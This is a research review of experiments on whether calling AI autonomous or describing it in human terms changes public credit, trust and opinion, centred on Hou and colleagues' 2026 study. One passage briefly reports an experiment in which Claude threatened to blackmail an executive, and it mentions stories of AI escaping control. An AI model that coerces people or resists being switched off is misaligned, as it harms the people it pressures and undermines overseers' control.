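In October 2018, Christie's sold the portrait *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500. Obvious, a Paris collective, had produced it with a neural network, apparently using code that Robbie Barrat, a nineteen-year-old artist, had put online. Obvious kept the money. In its publicity, Christie's said the portrait was "not the product of a human mind".

Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) based an experiment on the case in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* Participants read about a similar artwork and judged how responsible each party was: the artist who trained the program, the curator who chose the picture, the technologist who wrote the learning algorithm, the crowd whose pictures served as training material, and the AI itself. Some participants read a version that described the AI as a tool used by the artist, while others read one that described it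 as an artist acting for itself.

People who read about an AI artist assigned more responsibility to the AI and the technologist, and less to the human artist. They also divided $400,000 among the people involved, either as a reward if the picture had sold well or as a fine if it had broken copyright law. The artist's share again went down and the technologist's went up.

This is good evidence that a description of AI can change whom people hold responsible. It only partly confirms Johnson and Verdicchio's fear that calling machines autonomous makes people overlook the humans behind them. The artist became less prominent, but the technologist became more prominent, and people held the artist most responsible in both versions. Epstein and colleagues also acknowledge that the texts differed in more than language, since the AI in the second version behaved more independently. If a machine really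 does more of the work and an artist less, it is reasonable to give the artist less credit.

Experiments on trust have produced mixed results. In 2022, Markus Langer and colleagues reported that whether they called a decision-making system an algorithm, a computer program or artificial intelligence affected how complex people thought it was and how much they trusted it. In 2024, Nanna Inie, Emily Bender and colleagues tested whether describing AI products in human terms made people trust them more and found that, overall, it did not. Two years later, Inie and Bender nevertheless advised everyone to stop using such language, advice they could still defend on grounds of accuracy.

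### The metaphors people choose for themselves

Another approach is to ask people for their own comparisons. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked about a thousand Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like", over twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024. They sorted nearly 12,000 answers into 20 common metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a thief and a god. They also had a language model estimate how human each answer made AI sound, partly by checking whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". For example, "He is a teacher" is a more likely sentence than "It is a teacher", so comparing AI to a teacher gets a high score.

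Over the period, this measure of human-likeness rose by 34 percent and a similar measure of warmth by 41 percent. People tended to trust AI more if they compared it to a god or a brain, and less if they compared it to a thief. Together, the metaphors and the scores accounted for about a fifth of the variation in people's trust in AI, and slightly less of the variation in their willingness to use it.

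These links do not show that metaphors produce trust. Someone who already distrusts AI companies for taking artists' work will naturally say "thief". Describing AI in human terms also does not go with trust in every group. Women tended to describe AI in more human terms than men did, but trusted it less.

Cheng and colleagues cite the crime experiments as proof that metaphors matter, and write that the virus metaphor led people to endorse rehabilitation over punishment. In the original study, most people who read "virus" still proposed enforcement, though they were less likely to do so than people who read "beast".

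### The same articles with and without human verbs

Critics such as Rehak assume that people see AI systems differently when writers describe them in human terms. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of this assumption so far.

The researchers took published articles about large language models and about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products, and made two versions of each. In one version of a sentence about language models, nobody understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while in the other, nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers replaced verbs that suggest a person, so that a model "processes" a problem instead of thinking about it. They also made people the actors, so that companies use software to influence shoppers instead of the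 software influencing them. Bender and Inie recommend similar rewriting.

Between January and May 2026, the researchers collected 900 responses from Americans on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each person answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages, and answered questions again. They also took short tests on the articles, and the researchers excluded those who got fewer than seven of nine answers right, leaving 815 people. Of these, 718 had read one of the four main packets. The other 97 had read a "Doomsday" packet of openly alarming texts, included to check whether an hour's reading could change anyone's mind.

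Most studies of this kind report whether a difference is statistically significant. A non-significant result could mean that the wording had no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. Hou and colleagues instead used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results. Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads three times in four. Five heads in a row are about 7.6 times as likely with the weighted coin, so the Bayes factor in its favour is about 7.6. Hou and colleagues compared the hypothesis that the wording made no difference with the hypothesis that it made a difference of a plausible size. They treated a factor below 3 as inconclusive, above 3 as moderate evidence and above 10 as strong evidence.

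| Questions | Bayes factor for no effect of human language | Change after the alarming texts |
|---|---|---|
| How responsible are the user, the developer and the AI when it causes harm? | 6.7, 6.4 and 7.3 | Little or none for users and developers, unclear for the AI |
| Could people lose control of AI? | 7.1 | Unclear |
| Will AI replace doctors, teachers, experts and human company? | 9.2 for six questions combined | Little or none for the six combined |
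| How much can testing make AI safe? | 8.0 | Less confidence (factor of 37 for a change) |
| Is AI good or bad for society? | 8.2 | A more negative view (factor of 147,324 for a change) |

The middle column combines the results for both technologies. The study had 13 measures, counting the six questions about replacement separately, and 12 of them favoured no effect. The result was inconclusive for the other, which asked whether AI would equal human teachers. Seven of the 13 measures favoured no effect for language models alone, and ten did for recommendation systems alone. No measure gave even moderate evidence that human language had changed people's views.

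The alarming packet included a paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about AI, and a description of an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. People who read it lowered their rating of AI's effect on society by 0.4 points on a five-point scale, while every other group's rating rose slightly. One session was therefore enough to change opinions when the text gave people a reason to change them.

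Stories about AI escaping control had no clear effect on answers about losing control, probably because the questions changed. Before reading, people judged mild statements, such as that AI can influence opinions, but afterwards they judged stronger ones, such as that humans might be unable to turn AI off. Agreement fell in every group, but by only 0.14 points among readers of the alarming texts, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 among the others, so those readers had probably become more worried relative to everyone else. This flaw does not affect the main comparison, because people who read the two versions of an article answered the same questions.

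The researchers also asked people to describe a picture of a conversation with a chatbot, before and after reading, and used a language model to count the human terms in their descriptions. If people had picked up the vocabulary, that would have supported Rehak's account of how it spreads. Among those who read about language models, there was strong evidence (a factor of 18) that the two versions made no difference. Readers of the alarming texts used more human terms afterwards. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the factor of 2.7 is inconclusive by their standard.

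### How small an effect could have escaped notice

A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researchers think plausible. Hou and colleagues took an eighth of the scale as a small but meaningful effect. On a question with two answers, that is 12.5 percentage points, more than the gap of about eight points in Thibodeau and Boroditsky's two-policy experiment in 2015. When Hou and colleagues halved the expected effect and repeated the analysis for each technology, the evidence for no effect became much weaker. Only two of the 13 measures for language models and three for recommendation systems still favoured no effect. The combined figures were higher to begin with, so they should be more likely to still favour no effect after the same change.

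The study is therefore good evidence that describing AI with human verbs does not have a large effect on people's opinions of it after one reading. It is much weaker evidence against an effect as small as the one in the later crime experiments, so the two sets of results conflict less than they appear to.

### Why some wordings moved people and others did not

A description probably influences judgments about the thing it describes more than judgments about AI in general. People in the crime experiments read about Addison and then said what Addison should do. Epstein's participants judged responsibility for the artwork they had read about, and the drivers who heard the name "Autopilot" judged that system. Hou's participants read a general account of how language models work and then decided who was to blame when a restaurant's chatbot gave a customer the wrong opening hours. Epstein and Hou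 both asked about responsibility, but only Epstein found a shift.

The beast and virus metaphors also each suggest a policy, since people hunt beasts and treat viruses, but no particular policy follows from saying that a model "thinks". One reader may trust the model more with medical advice, and another may want the government to restrict it. If both reactions occur, they can cancel out in an average. The two groups' wording also differed less than it seems, because both read about "artificial intelligence" and took a test that mentioned a model's "reasoning process".

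Experiments may test milder language than the critics have in mind. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, found that the metaphors in analyses of political texts were typically more negative and more extreme than those in experiments. A scholar who studies the most inflammatory speeches can therefore easily reach different conclusions about metaphor than a psychologist who changes one noun in a calm report.

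Familiarity probably matters too. Steen and colleagues mention a theory that metaphors affect people only when people need them to understand a subject, and most people think they understand crime. AI was also familiar by 2026, and 89 percent of Hou's participants had used a chatbot. In 2020, probably few people had a settled opinion about who deserves credit for a picture made by a neural network. This would fit the idea that words matter most while a technology is still open to interpretation. But nobody has run the same experiment on one technology when it was new and again when it was familiar, so this explanation is still a guess.

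### What one session cannot test

Participants in these experiments read one text and answered within the hour, whereas people outside the laboratory meet the same words for years. In one of the original crime experiments, Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked people which part of Addison's problem they would investigate first. Of those who had read "beast", 40 percent chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22 percent of those who had read "virus". This suggests how a small effect might grow, since a person who keeps looking for information that suits a metaphor will find more of it. But the experiment ended before anyone read the information, so whether the effect accumulates is unknown.

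Repetition could also weaken a metaphor. Few people who hear of a computer virus think of doctors. In public debate, opponents also use their own words. An eight-point shift would decide many referendums, but only if it lasted until the vote and the other side had no effective reply. Experimenters also cannot find a comparison group that has never heard the term "artificial intelligence". The seven-country survey on regulating AI did not vary the word "race", and a survey that did would reach people who had already heard politicians talk of a race for years.

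Officials and experts know more than people who answer surveys for pay, have advisers, and often have an interest in the outcome. Steen and colleagues cite conflicting studies on whether political knowledge makes people easier or harder to influence, so it is unclear whether officials' greater knowledge protects them from the effects of a metaphor. Officials also read words with unusual care. The delegates in Geneva argued for years over single words, whereas many participants in the crime experiments could not recall the metaphor a few minutes later.

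Once a word is in a law, it can have effects without changing anyone's opinion. The word "infers" in the EU's AI Act probably excludes a benefits office's rule-following software, even if every official there thinks the software is dangerous. Researchers could measure these effects by giving lawyers the same cases under differently worded statutes and comparing their answers. To find out whether the legislature would have written a different law if the technology had a different name, a historian would have to study the drafts and hearings.
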